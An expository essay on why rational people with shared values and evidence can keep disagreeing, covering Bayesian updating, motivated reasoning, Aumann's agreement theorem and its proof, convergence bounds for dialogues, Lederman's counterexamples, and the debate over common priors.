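# How rational people with the same values can go on disagreeing after sharing their evidence

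## Beliefs, values and the inference being tested

Persistent disagreement is a difference of opinion about a matter of fact that remains after the parties have shared their evidence. Philosophers, economists and psychologists who study it all have to deal with the suspicion that at least one party has reasoned badly, or that the parties want different things and their wishes have shaped their beliefs.

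Henderson (2026), in *Polarization and Disagreement*, gives the example of a murder trial. The jurors hear that police found a weapon like the murder weapon in the defendant's house, and that the DNA traces on the body do not match the defendant's. One juror weighs the evidence carefully and decides that the defendant is very likely guilty. Another concludes that guilt is very unlikely. The first juror naturally suspects the second of bias. Since background beliefs should have some influence on how a person reads evidence, a charge of bias needs a standard for how much influence is too much. Henderson, like many others, uses Bayes' rule as that standard.

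### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. First, credences must obey the laws of probability, so a person's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. Second, a person who learns something new must drop every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up their credences in the remaining ones by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. The credence before this step is called the prior, and the credence after it is called the posterior.

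For comparing two people, the handiest version of the rule uses odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is that probability divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false.

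Suppose a juror begins with a credence of 20% in guilt, which is odds of 1:4. The juror thinks police had a 60% chance of finding such a weapon in the house if the defendant is guilty, and a 10% chance if the defendant is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, and the posterior is 60%. A second juror, who starts at 5% and agrees about both likelihoods, goes from odds of 1:19 to 6:19 and ends at 24%.

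A Bayesian's posterior odds depend on the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, not on what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that evidence affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio. That ratio in turn depends on background assumptions. A blood test bears on a diagnosis only given some view of how each disease affects the blood, and the weapon bears on guilt only given some view of how many innocent households own one. Scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods. When everyone does agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), any remaining dispute about what the result means comes from differences in prior probabilities.

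### From belief to action

Wants come in when a person has to do something. Weather forecasters have a simple model for this. Someone can pay a cost C for a precaution against a bad event, or can do nothing and suffer a loss L if the event happens. The precaution costs C either way. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice on average when

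p > C/L

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, takes a ratio of 1/10 as typical for users of weather warnings and considers a hazard, such as freezing temperatures, that occurs one day in thirty. A user who knows only that base rate should not protect, since 1/30 is less than 1/10. After a forecast of a 20% chance of frost, the same user should protect.

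Now take three fruit growers, each with a crop worth 100 at risk from frost tonight.

| Grower | Credence in frost | Cost of protecting | C/L | Expected loss if unprotected | Protects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5% | 1 | 1% | 5 | Yes |
| Theo | 5% | 10 | 10% | 5 | No |
| Ines | 20% | 10 | 10% | 20 | Yes |

Mara and Theo believe exactly the same thing about the weather but act differently because their thresholds differ. Theo also acts differently from Ines, because they have different credences despite sharing a threshold. Mara and Ines act the same way even though they differ in both credence and threshold. A neighbour who could see only which orchards had their heaters on would group Mara with Ines and not with Theo, and would be wrong about who agrees with whom.

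The ratio C/L is only a rough stand-in for values. Theo's may be high because fuel is expensive where he lives or because he doesn't much mind losing the crop, and only the second reason concerns his values. In a public dispute, C and L also depend on factual estimates of how bad the event would be and how well the precaution would work. The ratio also leaves out attitude to risk. Stephenson notes that many people care more about avoiding a very large total loss than about the average loss. In his worked example, the warning system with the lowest expected loss had a false alarm rate of 0.08, while the one that best limited unusually large monthly losses had a rate of 0.23. Two users with the same forecasts and the same C and L could therefore reasonably want different warnings.

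Philosophers use a more general version of the same calculation. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagines someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and skating is as good as a soaking is bad. Weighting each outcome's value by these odds and adding the results gives 4 − 1 = 3, which favours skating. If the soaking were five times as bad, the sum would be 4 − 5 = −1, and the skater should stay on the bank, even though their beliefs about the ice would be the same. Jeffrey reads Socrates' defence of inquiry in the *Meno* the same way. If knowledge is valuable enough, looking for it makes sense even when the probability of success is as low as 0.001. Acting on a hypothesis is therefore poor evidence that a person thinks it likely.

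### The inference

People do sometimes establish that their credences differ, and not merely their actions. There is then a tempting argument that the difference must still come down to values:

1. Both sides have seen the same evidence.
2. Rational people who have seen the same evidence would have the same credences.
3. The two sides do not have the same credences.
4. So a difference in values explains the gap.

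The argument's conclusion needs the further assumption that neither side has made a mistake, since an error of memory or arithmetic is not a difference in values. Step 1 is also rarely strictly true. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, notes that a single observation of two people disagreeing has several possible explanations, including different starting beliefs and different news sources. If both sides do reason carefully and have pooled what they know, the conclusion depends on step 2, the claim that shared evidence determines what a rational person believes, which is the step examined from here on.

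Bayes' rule governs how credences change but does not supply the prior, which is an input. Bayesians disagree about which priors are rational. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, for instance that people spread their credence evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to.

If step 2 fails, people's continued disagreement is not enough to show that they want different things. Finding out whether the people in an actual dispute are rational, or whether their values play a part in it, would still require evidence about those people.

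Cowen and Hanson (2004) make a similar argument in *Are Disagreements Honest?* Disagreements usually persist, and often grow stronger, once people become aware of them. Yet a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann shows that Bayesians cannot disagree if they would believe the same things given the same information and are fully aware of each other's opinions. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people favour their own reasoning over other people's, disapprove of that habit in others, and deceive themselves about having it. They too infer a fault in how people form beliefs from the fact that they go on disagreeing, but they attribute it to self-deception rather than a clash of values. They acknowledge that the argument is weakest in its assumption of common priors, which they say makes a big difference, while most of Aumann's other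 assumptions can be loosened without much harm. They ask whether disagreements are honest partly to avoid having to settle which differences in priors are rational.

The test case is the long dispute over catastrophic risk from AI. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* observes that informed people draw opposite conclusions from the same systems.

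### Where values can enter

Mara and Theo's values (or at least their stakes) affect which actions they choose but not their credences. Values can also affect what people are willing to assert. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

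Differences of this kind are easy to mistake for differences of belief. Suppose two toxicologists are both 95% confident that a drug is safe, but one will call a drug safe at 90% confidence and the other only at 99%. The first says the drug is safe, and the second replies that nobody has shown it to be. Asking each of them for a number would show that their credences are identical.

Jeffrey thought scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis without accepting or rejecting it, because the same hypothesis can be put to different uses. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and the same probability that it is free of live virus could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so no single level of probability is enough for acceptance. Rudner had already rejected this proposal, arguing that to state that the probability is p is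 itself to accept a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, criticize Rudner's argument on other grounds. They hold that scientists can disagree rationally on grounds of evidence alone, and that letting social values set the standard of proof invites wishful thinking. Who is right matters less for the inference about disagreement, because neither Rudner nor Jeffrey treats the seriousness of an error as a reason to think the drug more or less likely to be toxic. For Rudner it bears on whether a scientist should accept a hypothesis, and for Jeffrey it bears only on what someone should do, such as whether to inoculate a child.

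Motivated reasoning does reach the credence. The term covers forming beliefs under the pull of what one wishes to be true or gets rewarded for believing. Rudner took care to keep it apart from his own argument: that scientists have personal leanings is a familiar complaint, he noted, and the familiar answer is that they should try to keep those leanings out of their results. Thaler writes it as one extra term in Bayes' rule. In logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding, the model comes to

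log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (motive to believe H − motive to believe not-H)

where φ is the person's susceptibility to motives. At φ = 0 this is ordinary Bayesian updating. At higher values the person behaves as if they had received an additional piece of evidence for the more attractive conclusion.

This is also why motive is hard to spot from outside. If the juror who moved from 20% to 60% on hearing about the weapon also wants a conviction strongly enough to double the odds, that juror ends at 3:1, or 75%. Another juror with the same prior has no such wish, but thinks very few innocent people own a weapon like that and so uses a likelihood ratio of 12. This juror also ends at 75%, so someone who knows only their final credences cannot tell which of them wanted a conviction.

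Thaler's experiment gets around the problem by giving people news from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans guessed the answers to factual questions on nine politically charged topics, each choosing a figure they thought as likely to be too high as too low. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them that the true answer was above or below their figure, and they judged which kind of source it was. Given how they had chosen the figure, "above" and "below" were equally likely from either kind of source, so the message should not have changed their view of the source. Yet participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. So motive shifts credences by a moderate amount. The experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary disagreement motive accounts for, because it deliberately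 removes differences in priors and likelihoods.

### Staying apart and moving apart

Persistent disagreement requires only that credences still differ once the evidence is shared. Polarization also requires that the same evidence move the parties' credences in opposite directions, further apart. Henderson's jurors ended up far apart, but that alone does not show whether they polarized.

A widening gap alone is not enough to show it. The two jurors who began at 20% and 5% and agreed about the weapon finished at 60% and 24%. The gap between them grew from 15 percentage points to 36, but both moved towards guilt and the ratio between their odds did not change.

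A case adapted from Henderson, with numbers added, shows how polarization can happen. Two detectives, Alice and Bob, agree that either suspect A or suspect B is the culprit, and that the culprit left a handwritten letter at the scene. Alice's credence that it was A is 60%, and Bob's is 40%. The handwriting is cramped. Alice thinks cramped writing is twice as likely if A wrote the letter as if B did, and Bob thinks the reverse. Alice's odds on A therefore double from 3:2 to 3:1, raising her credence to 75%, while Bob's halve from 2:3 to 1:3, lowering his to 25%. Both may be following Bayes' rule correctly. One piece of evidence can move two Bayesians in opposite directions only if they disagree about its likelihood ratio, or about some background matter on which that ratio depends, because a shared ratio above 1 raises everyone's odds and one below 1 lowers them.

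## Aumann's agreement theorem and what it assumes

Cowen and Hanson built their charge of dishonesty on Aumann's theorem. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) wrote that people with the same priors "cannot agree to disagree". His theorem is that if two people start from the same prior, and each knows the other's current credence in a particularly thorough way, then those credences must be equal. The theorem also bears on the claim that rational people with the same evidence would have the same credences, and it is stronger in one respect, because Aumann's two people may have quite different evidence.

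### Partitions and common knowledge

A card game makes the definitions easier to follow. A dealer shuffles nine cards numbered 1 to 9 and draws one without showing it. Ada and Ben want to know whether it is a 3 or a 4. The dealer privately tells each of them which group the card belongs to, using different groups for the two players:

- Ada's groups: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}
- Ben's groups: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

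Both players know both lists. Each list is an information partition, a division of all the possible states of the world into non-overlapping cells. A person learns only which cell contains the true state. In Aumann's general model, a state is a complete description of the world, including who learns what, so he can assume without loss of generality that both people know the partitions.

Suppose the card is a 1. Ada knows that it is a 1, 2 or 3, so her credence in "3 or 4" is 1/3. Ben knows only that it is one of the first four cards, so his credence is 1/2. They disagree even though each knows the other's credence. Ada can work out Ben's because all three cards she thinks possible are in his first cell, and Ben can work out Ada's because it would be 1/3 for any of the four cards he thinks possible.

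They do not yet have common knowledge of their credences. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. As far as Ben knows, the card might be a 4. If it were, Ada would have the cell {4, 5, 6}, and she could not tell whether Ben's credence was 1/2 (if the card was a 4) or 0 (if it was a 5 or 6). So Ben does not know that Ada knows his credence. Aumann likewise uses a four-state example to show that the theorem fails if people merely know each other's posteriors.

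A single set can replace the endless list of conditions. The set starts with the true card, the 1. Ada's cell for the 1 adds the 2 and the 3. Ben's cell for the 3 adds the 4, Ada's cell for the 4 adds the 5 and 6, and two more steps of this kind add the rest of the pack. Each step corresponds to one more layer of "she thinks he might think". The states reached this way form one block of the meet, the finest partition that splits none of Ada's or Ben's cells. An event is common knowledge if it holds at every state in the block that contains the true state.

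In this game the meet has a single block, the whole pack, so at the start Ada and Ben have no common knowledge about the card beyond the rules. If Ben's groups had been {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, the meet would have had those same two blocks, and drawing a 1 would have made it common knowledge that the card was no higher than 3.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two people have the same prior P over the states, and each updates it by Bayes' rule on their own cell. If it is common knowledge at the true state that one person's posterior for an event A is q₁ and the other's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

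To prove this, let M be the block of the meet that contains the true state. M consists of whole cells of Ada's partition, C₁, C₂ and so on, with no overlaps. Since her posterior is common knowledge, it must be q₁ on every one of these cells. For each cell, then,

P(A and Cⱼ) = q₁ × P(Cⱼ)

Adding these equations over all the cells in M gives

P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M)

so q₁ = P(A | M). Ben's cells also fill M exactly, and the same addition gives q₂ = P(A | M). The two posteriors are equal because both equal the probability of A given M.

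Ada's credence over the whole block is a weighted average of her credences on its cells, so if those are all the same number, her credence over the block is that number too. In the card game, Ada's possible credences are 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which average 2/9 over the pack. Ben's are 1/2, 0 and 0, which also average 2/9 when weighted by the size of his cells. Two people with the same prior must have the same average, so Ada's credence could not be 1/3 on every card while Ben's was 1/2 on every card.

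Aumann wrote that he published the result with some diffidence because it is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. The proof uses only the prior and the partitions, not the two people's preferences.

### A conversation in numbers

With the card still a 1, Ada and Ben can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their credences and nothing else.

| Speaker | Credence announced | Cards that remain possible to someone who hears only the announcements |
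|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| Ada | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

Ada's opening announcement of 1/3 rules out the 7, 8 and 9, because she would have said 0 on those cards. Ben already knew the card was none of these, so he keeps his credence of 1/2 and announces it. He would have said 0 on a 5 or higher, so his announcement leaves only the first four cards. Ada already knew the card was one of those four, so she repeats her 1/3.

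Ben changes his mind when Ada repeats her credence. If the card had been a 4, Ada would have started with {4, 5, 6}, and Ben's announcement of 1/2 would have ruled out the 5 and the 6, so she would have announced a credence of 1. Because she did not, Ben can rule out the 4, which leaves him with the 1, 2 and 3 and a credence of 1/3. He can work this out even though neither of them has mentioned a card and Ada's credence has not changed.

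Ada and Ben end up with the credence they would have reached by showing each other their cells, but agreement does not guarantee this. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe two firms, each of which knows only whether it is making a profit itself. Suppose all four combinations of profit and loss are equally likely, and the question is whether the two firms are in the same position. Each firm's credence is 1/2 whatever its own results, so the firms agree at once and learn nothing from further announcements. If they compared their accounts, they would know the answer.

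Agreement also doesn't have to bring people closer to the truth. *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of this literature by Bonanno and Nehring (1997), gives the example of two scientists who begin with a credence of 75% in a false proposition. They run different experiments, exchange posteriors until they agree, and end at 7/9, or about 78%. Neither makes a mistake, but their evidence happens to be misleading.

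### How long agreement takes

The card players needed four announcements. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that a process of this kind always ends in agreement after finitely many steps if the two people share a prior and each has a finite partition. For any number n, they could construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at the next. They also found that cases like the two firms, where the agreed credence differs from the one that direct exchange of information would give, are rare. With probability 1, the announcements lead in one step to the same credence as full exchange, because if the probabilities have no special symmetry, different cells produce different credences, and a person's exact credence reveals their cell.

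In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) later showed that an outsider can conclude almost nothing from a transcript of such a conversation. Any finite sequence of announced credences could be the opening of a conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior, provided that if one of them announces a credence of 0 or 1, the other agrees immediately. For example, both might announce 1/4 twice and then move to 3/4, or one might repeat 3/4 and the other 1/4 for several rounds before the second moves to 3/4. So when two people keep repeating themselves, an observer cannot prove from the numbers alone that either is irrational. But the proof works by constructing a prior and a pair of partitions to fit each transcript, so it gives no reason to think that real arguments usually have this structure.

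A conversation that is sure to end might still take longer than a lifetime. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that this was why honest, rational people go on disagreeing, and found that it was not. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many messages two people need before their estimates probably agree to within a small margin ε, where "probably" means with a chance of at least 1 − δ under their common prior. The answer is at most

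1 / (δ × ε²)

This comes to 64 messages for a 75% chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points, and 8,000 for a 95% chance of agreeing to within 5 points. Surprisingly, the formula has no term for how much the two people know, so in the worst case two experts with decades of separate experience need no more messages than two people with a few facts each.

Aaronson's proof tracks the average of the squared estimates. Call Ada's announced estimate a and Ben's revised estimate, after hearing it, b. Because b takes account of everything that a conveyed, as well as what Ben already knew,

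average of b² − average of a² = average of (b − a)²

where the averages are over the common prior. While the chance of a gap wider than ε is still at least δ, the right-hand side is greater than δ × ε², so each message raises the average square by more than that amount. Estimates between 0 and 1 cannot have an average square above 1, and this limits the number of messages. A bound of the same order holds even if the two people say only whether their estimate is high, low or medium compared with that of someone who has heard the conversation and knows nothing else.

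Aaronson knew that human arguments do not go like this, and he draws one difference from a result of Hanson's. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she has no reason to expect it to be lower than her own. Few people enter an argument expecting this of either side. The guarantee is also relative to the common prior, so it may never apply if that prior is badly wrong about the world. The computations are also heavy. The running time of Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power does not depend on how much they know, but it grows so fast as ε shrinks that he calls the method impractical.

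More recent work assumes less than full Bayesian rationality. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) consider a doctor and a predictive model that exchange forecasts about a new patient each day and then see the outcome. Instead of a common prior, they assume that both forecasters are calibrated, roughly as a weather forecaster is if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. This has to hold separately for each combination of a forecaster's current number and the other's latest one: across the days when the doctor answers the model's 40% with 60%, for instance, the outcomes should average 60%. Then, over a long enough run, the doctor and the model agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most 1/(δ × ε²) rounds, which is Aaronson's bound. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than either's opening ones.

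Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy this condition automatically, so the result covers Aumann's case and many others. But calibration requires a long series of similar questions with known answers. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues prove agreement only for Bayesians who share a prior, so their weaker assumptions do not help with a dispute about something that will happen at most once.

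Agreement can also be a roundabout way of solving a problem. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) is about people who tell each other which action they expect to be best. The number of bits they send before agreeing can be arbitrarily large, even in problems they could solve with a short exchange of well-chosen messages.

### Four assumptions behind the proof

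Aaronson concluded that since complexity is not much of an obstacle, people who want to explain disagreement should look again at where differences in priors come from. Others have reasoned in a similar way: people plainly do disagree in public, so their priors cannot be the same. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that this does not follow. Aumann's proof relies on four assumptions that the usual one-line statement of the theorem leaves out. The two people must have common knowledge

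- of which prior they share,
- that they both conditionalize on it,
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and
- that they update only on truths.

Lederman drops each assumption in turn. In the examples below, the two people share a prior, conditionalize on it, know what they know and learn only truths. But because they lack common knowledge of one of these facts, they can disagree openly and indefinitely.

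**A commonly known prior.** The six states in Lederman's opening example can be thought of as rolls of a die. Evens learns whether the roll is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Odds learns whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). The roll is a 1, and both have the prior for a fair die, so Evens assigns probability 1/2 to the roll being even and Odds assigns 1/3.

With a fair-die prior, Odds would assign a probability of 2/3 after a high roll, so saying "1/3" would reveal that the roll was low. But in Lederman's example, Odds would have had a different prior if the roll had been high, giving the 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9. Conditionalizing that prior on a high roll also gives 1/3. Odds therefore announces 1/3 and Evens announces 1/2 whatever the roll, and neither can learn anything from the other's announcement. Odds knows that they share a prior on this roll, but cannot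 rule out that the roll was a 3. If it was a 3, Evens could not rule out a 4, and so could not rule out that Odds had the unusual prior.

Two people can still disagree when they have common knowledge that they share a prior, if they lack common knowledge of which prior it is. Lederman gives a seven-state example in which two such people keep assigning probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2. Someone who believes that only one prior is rational can accept this possibility, since which prior is rational might depend on facts about physics that nobody yet knows.

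Aumann's theorem assumes it is common knowledge that both people conditionalize on their evidence. Suppose Arnheim and Diotima both know that a die is fair. Arnheim learns whether the roll is low or high, and Diotima learns whether it is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4, 5, 6}. Arnheim's credence that the roll is a 1 or a 6 is 1/3 either way. Diotima's is 1/2 if she learns {1, 2}. If she learned {3, 4, 5, 6}, conditionalizing would give 1/4, but she would mistakenly put half her credence on the 6 and so also answer 1/2. If the roll is a 1, she reasons correctly, but Arnheim cannot tell this from her answer, so he has no reason to change his credence.

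**Knowing that one knows.** Clarisse looks at a rectangle from some distance and cannot distinguish heights or widths that differ by less than 0.6 cm. An experimenter has rolled an eight-sided die. Six of the results mean showing her one of these rectangles, with nothing else to go on (measurements in centimetres):

10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11

With the remaining two results, she sees the 10 × 10 or the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle along with a card saying that it is one of those two. If she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle without the card, she knows that it isn't the 11 × 10.5 one. But she doesn't know that she knows this, because for all she knows she is looking at the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, in which case she couldn't have excluded the 11 × 10.5 one.

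Walter knows the rules and sees nothing. He and Clarisse consider whether the rectangle is extreme, meaning any of the four other than the 10.5 × 10.5 and the 11 × 10.5. Five of the eight results give an extreme rectangle, so Walter's credence is 5/8. Clarisse's credence is 1/2 in every case. For example, if the rectangle is 10 × 10 and there is no card, two rectangles remain possible to her, and one is extreme. If it is 10.5 × 10.5 and there is no card, four remain possible, and two are extreme.

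The proof fails here because Clarisse's possible sets of information overlap. Adding them up counts the middle rectangles more often than the others, so her credence over the whole experiment need not match the number she gives each time. If she sees the card, she knows exactly what she knows, but the disagreement persists because Walter cannot tell that this is one of those cases.

**Updating only on truths.** Suppose two people, Yes and Maybe, start with equal credences in two states, α and β. The actual state is β. Yes is certain of β, but would have been certain of it even in α. Maybe thinks both states are possible. Neither believes anything false, but Yes has a credence of 0 in α and Maybe has a credence of 1/2, and both are fully aware of the difference. Maybe does not give way, because Yes would have sounded just as certain if wrong. Lederman suggests that this is perhaps the most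 intuitive case of rational people agreeing to disagree, since people very often think others may be mistaken.

Aumann wrote that some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree heartily, and that this might count as evidence against common priors. He added that the evidence is not conclusive, because even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of systematic bias.

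The averaging in Aumann's proof limits how much disagreement can result from doubts about a person's prior or about their conditionalizing. If only one of the two people is under suspicion, the gap between their credences can be no larger than the probability, given M and under the common prior, of the states in which that person would depart from the prior or from conditionalization. Evens and Odds differ by 1/6, which is within the limit of 1/2 set by the probability of the suspect states, the high rolls. A gap of 60 percentage points would require suspect states with a probability of at least 60%.

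Weakening common knowledge also has a limited effect. Lehrer and Samet report a result by Monderer and Samet for people who have common belief of their posteriors to degree p, meaning that each has a credence of at least p in what the posteriors actually are, a credence of at least p that the other does too, and so on. Their posteriors can differ only by a bounded amount. So people with a common prior can disagree a lot only if they have a good deal of doubt about each other's beliefs.

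### What people fail to share

Each of Lederman's pairs would agree if they pooled their information. Evens and Odds would both know that the roll was a 1 or a 2, and both would have a credence of 1/2. Walter would change his credence to 1/2 if Clarisse told him about the card. But the theorem and its counterexamples concern people who exchange opinions rather than all their information. Aaronson remarks that people would clearly agree if they exchanged everything they knew, but that they don't have their whole lives to talk to each other.

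Even people with plenty of time leave much of their evidence unshared. Some of it is hard to put into words. The doctor in Collina and colleagues' example has felt how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to enter into a computer and almost as hard to describe to a colleague. People also forget evidence and keep the conclusion. A surgeon who has distrusted a technique for twenty years may remember few of the operations that led to the distrust, though they were good evidence at the time and her credence still reflects them. Other evidence is confidential or seems too obvious to mention.

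In principle, people can share a credence in place of evidence they cannot share. The surgeon can say that she thinks the technique has a 30% chance of success, and a listener who knows how she forms her opinions can learn from that number. But the number doesn't show how much evidence she has. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias and two people who start out thinking every bias equally likely. If one has seen one head in one toss and the other has seen three heads in four tosses, both have a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will land heads.

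Suppose Ada reports 2/3 and Ben reports 1/3. If each has made one toss, the pooled evidence is one head and one tail, and both should move to 1/2. If Ada has made one toss and Ben has made ten, of which three were heads, the pooled evidence is four heads in eleven tosses, and both should move to 5/13, or about 38%. Their first reports are the same in both cases, so they can't work out the right estimate from those reports alone. Further rounds of announcements would bring them to agreement if they had common knowledge of the things on Lederman's list, but without it they would have to tell each other about their tosses.

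Two people who have read the same report may still have different evidence, because each has also learned other things that affect how they interpret it. A Bayesian's credence depends on all of this evidence. If two people's credences still differ after a long discussion, the cause may be something that neither managed to say, so it would be premature to blame their priors or values.

### The joint prior

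Now suppose that people could overcome all these obstacles and pool their evidence completely. The prior in Aumann's theorem is a joint prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses and evidence together, so it includes the likelihoods as well as the initial credence in each hypothesis. If E is everything that the two people know between them, each of them computes

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

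and both quantities on the right come from the joint prior. With the same joint prior and the same E, they get the same answer. This is trivial, and needs neither common knowledge nor a dialogue. If people still disagree once they have pooled all their evidence, then either they had different joint priors or at least one of them falls short of the ideal, for instance by failing to conditionalize.

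Having the same joint prior is much more demanding than starting with the same credence in a hypothesis. If the detectives Alice and Bob had both started at 50% for suspect A, Alice would still have moved up to 67% and Bob down to 33%, because they read the cramped handwriting in opposite ways. Aumann's theorem does not settle whether rationality requires people to have the same joint prior.

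## Different priors and how far shared evidence removes them

Suppose two people have pooled all their evidence and agree on how probable each piece of it would be if a hypothesis were true, and if it were false. They then differ only in the credence each had in the hypothesis to begin with. In the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, both add the same log likelihood ratio to their log odds, so the gap between their log odds stays the same, however much more evidence of this kind they share. Their credences can still end up close together, because very high odds all correspond to probabilities close to 100%.

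### The same evidence on two scales

In a study of AI risk, the median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% among the sceptical forecasters and 20% among the worried ones. If Petra takes the first figure as her prior and Felix takes the second, her odds are about 1:832 and his are 1:4, so his are about 208 times hers.

| Shared likelihood ratio | Petra's credence | Felix's credence | Gap in percentage points | Felix's odds divided by Petra's |
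|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 | 208 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 208 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 | 208 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 | 208 |
| 100,000 | 99.2% | 99.996% | 0.8 | 208 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves Felix by 51 percentage points and Petra by about one. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, though someone who surveyed them before and after might well think Petra had ignored the evidence. The gap between their probabilities is widest, at 87 points, when the likelihood ratio reaches about 58. At that point Felix is as confident that the hypothesis is true as Petra is that it is false. The gap narrows as the likelihood ratio rises further.

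A small gap in percentage points can still matter. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/10, Petra and Felix both think the hypothesis unlikely and are only 2.4 points apart. But if a precaution is worth taking only when the hypothesis is more than 1% likely, Felix has reason to take it and Petra doesn't. When both are more than 99% confident in the hypothesis, Petra sees a 0.8% chance that it is false and Felix sees a 0.004% chance, which matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for that case.

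We can also measure the distance between Felix and Petra in observations. If each observation doubles the odds, Felix reaches 50% after two observations and Petra passes it after ten. Petra needs seven or eight more observations than Felix to reach any given credence. That delay hardly matters when hundreds of observations are still to come.

### Whether rational people may start apart

Petra and Felix reason in the same way from different starting points, so whether their disagreement is rational depends on whether rational people may have different priors. Economists use the name "Harsanyi doctrine", after the game theorist John Harsanyi, for the view that they may not. Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that, on this view, perfectly rational people with the same information have nothing to disagree about, so any difference in their probabilities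 must come from a difference in information. Cowen and Hanson illustrate the doctrine's appeal with a jury. It would be disturbing if jurors' honest beliefs about guilt depended on personal characteristics unrelated to what they knew about the crime.

If only one prior is rational, someone should be able to say what it is. Harsanyi suggested criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference, the objective Bayesians' rule of spreading credence evenly. But the probabilities that the principle of indifference gives depend on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to a metre, and that is all anyone knows. Spreading credence evenly over the length of the side gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is under half a metre. Spreading it evenly over the volume gives 1/8, because such a cube has a volume under an eighth of a cubic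 metre. Two people who follow the principle can therefore start with odds that differ by a factor of seven.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept personal preferences but not personal probabilities. Most of them use the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, which derives both separately for each person. According to Hédoin, Morris found that most defences of common priors are pragmatic. One such defence is that a theorist who could choose everyone's priors freely could explain any behaviour. Hédoin replies that a theorist who can choose everyone's preferences has the same freedom, which economists have come to accept.

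Another objection is that it is unclear what a common prior is. The economist Faruk Gul considered two readings in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). On the first, the prior is what people believed at some earlier time, before any of them learned anything private. The assumption of a common prior then has a clear meaning, but nothing in Bayesian theory implies that people agreed at that time. On the second, there was no earlier time. People have only their present beliefs about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on, and the prior is a notational device for summarizing them. Gul argued that it then makes no sense to ask whether the prior is common.

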